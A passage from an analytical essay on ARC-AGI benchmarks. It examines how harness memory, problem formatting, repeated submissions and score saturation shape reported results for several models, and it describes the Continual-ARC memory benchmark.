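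Ability is probably part of the explanation, because a model can be good at finding a rule from examples but bad at collecting the examples. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle fits into one prompt, and all the evidence is there from the start. In a game, the model has to decide what to try, remember what happened and work out what counts as winning.

The test conditions explain another part. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game when its earlier reasoning was retained, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. The table doesn't name the harness used for each score, so differences in memory may explain some of the spread in the middle group. But the harness can't explain all of it, because Gemini 4 Argon, the highest scorer in that group, still scored 49.8% in the standard harness, about 20 times as much as Inkling 2 Small.

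### Which part of the system earned the score

A model's score can change a great deal when only the presentation of the problem changes. Banwait compared nine ways of describing the ARC-AGI-3 games to a model and scored the model's understanding against a 28-point answer key written in advance. A plain list of every cell scored 3. A list of each object's possible role, such as player or goal, with an easy way to test each guess, scored 20. Adding relations computed by ordinary code raised this to 25. The best description used about 370 tokens per frame, compared with 3,500 for a raw grid with tables of its parts.

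Small formatting choices also affect results on the static puzzles. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), writing grids as comma-separated values worked better than many alternatives, especially for large grids, and forcing the model to answer in a strict data format made its results worse. Either choice could change the outcome of a close comparison between a system that searches over programs and one that reasons in text, even though neither has anything to do with that difference.

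Luck also inflates leaderboard scores. Across the two 2026 contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, or about twelve per team. If identical runs vary as much as NVARC's did, a team that submitted the same system twelve times and reported its best score would gain about three points on average. The final ranking uses the private tasks, which removes most of this advantage, but many papers quote public leaderboard scores.

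### Three results and the four conditions

The table applies the conditions to three of the best-known results.

| Condition | o3, December 2024: 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | Fields Model, December 2026: 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2, November 2026: 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tasks are novel | Partly. The test tasks were hidden, but OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. | Partly. The tasks were private, but the format has been public since 2019. | Mostly. The games were hidden and share few mechanics with the public ones. |
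| No hidden component of the other kind | Unclear. OpenAI has not explained how it chose among 1,024 answers. | Open to inspection, because the solution is open source. | Unclear. The model could have used tools behind the interface. |
| Rivals had comparable resources | No. Each task cost about $4,560. | Yes at test time, when every entrant had the same hardware and hours. Training budgets were the entrants' own. | No. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features. |
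| The score comes from the method | Unclear. Nobody outside OpenAI tested a version without the puzzle training. | Unclear. News reports do not describe the method. | Partly. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard harness. |

None of the three results meets all four conditions. GPT-6.2 has the strongest claim to novelty, but the least is known publicly about it. The competition winner is the best documented but has the weakest claim to novelty. Even together, the two don't meet all the conditions, because the well-documented open systems near the top, such as Frieder's, run code and so can't show that a network can succeed without it. The closed models may have succeeded without code, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

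The o3 result established that systems built on language models can solve most of ARC-AGI-1. The competition result shows that a system can score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 without a company's secret methods or a large budget at test time. GPT-6.2's score shows that a language model can master unfamiliar games without a hand-made language or planner, since ARC Prize supplied neither.

### Full marks and earlier failures

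Once several systems approach the maximum score, a benchmark no longer separates them. At a true success rate of 95%, chance alone moves a score on 120 tasks by about two points in either direction, which is as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2. A perfect score is also imprecise, since a model that fails 5% of games of a certain kind would still get through 55 of them without a failure about 6% of the time.

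Saturation also makes it harder to tell whether two methods solve different puzzles. Li and colleagues' induction and transduction models differed on at least 58 of 400 tasks. But two systems that each fail six of 120 tasks can differ on at most twelve, however different their methods are.

Low scores have been as easy to misread as high ones. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) said the benchmark exposed missing abilities that do not "spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'" and would require new ideas. In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues concluded from the drop in scores between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that neural and symbolic systems shared fundamental limitations in combining rules. By November, GPT-6.2 scored less than three points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

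Scores on the games rose in the same way, but faster. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to explain why both scored below 1%. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% "scandalous". Less than two months later, GPT-6 scored 99.95%.

These failures came from particular models, tested in a particular harness at a particular date, so they did not prove that reasoning in text was the wrong method. The claim about scaling may still hold in a narrow form, because *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, models answering without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Developers overcame this problem by training models to reason at length, after making the old kind of model bigger had not been enough.

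The same caution applies to symbolic search. FairlySymbolic's low score on ARC-AGI-2 is the result of one small project, so it does not establish what search could do with a better language, or with anything like the money that companies have spent on language models.

### ARC-AGI-4 and Continual-ARC

Designers can respond to a saturated test by changing the format or by measuring something else. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The organisers argue that 2026's results, including the Riemann proof, show that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. The evidence on novel reasoning is weakest for invention, because most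 experiments on new combinations test whether a system can put familiar operations together, and few test whether it can come up with an operation it lacks.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) instead measures whether a system keeps what it learns. Most of the test-time methods discard their work after each puzzle. In the main version of this benchmark, a system gets 200 puzzles in a row that follow only 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so a system can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

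The system starts with only the input grid. Each example pair it requests uses one point, as does each wrong answer. A failed puzzle counts as 16 points, the whole budget. A system that requests three examples and answers correctly on its second attempt uses four points, or 25% of the budget.

After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests. One has 100 new grids for the 25 familiar rules, which measures memory. The other has 100 tasks with rules that the system has not met, which measures generalisation. The score is the share of spending that the system saves compared with an identical one whose memory the researchers wipe before every puzzle. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model:

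| What the system keeps | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The example pairs it has bought | 37% | −1% |
| A Python program for each rule, checked on the examples | 65% | 3% |
| Weights updated to imitate a stronger model | 57% | 29% |

Stored programs were the best form of memory but barely helped with new rules, as expected, because a program for one rule doesn't solve another. Only the updated weights made the model noticeably better at new rules. Notes the model wrote for itself in an ordinary agent harness produced no measurable savings, even on familiar rules.

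This result favours learning in weights over storing symbols, but two features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, the model learned its weights from a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which read expert guidance as it played, so part of the gain comes from good teaching. Second, the program library stored each program whole. A library of shared parts, like DreamCoder's, could help more with new rules, but Lenton and colleagues did not test one.

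The rules in the published streams are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. To verify results from other groups, Lenton and colleagues run the submitted system on 50 new rules that only they have seen.
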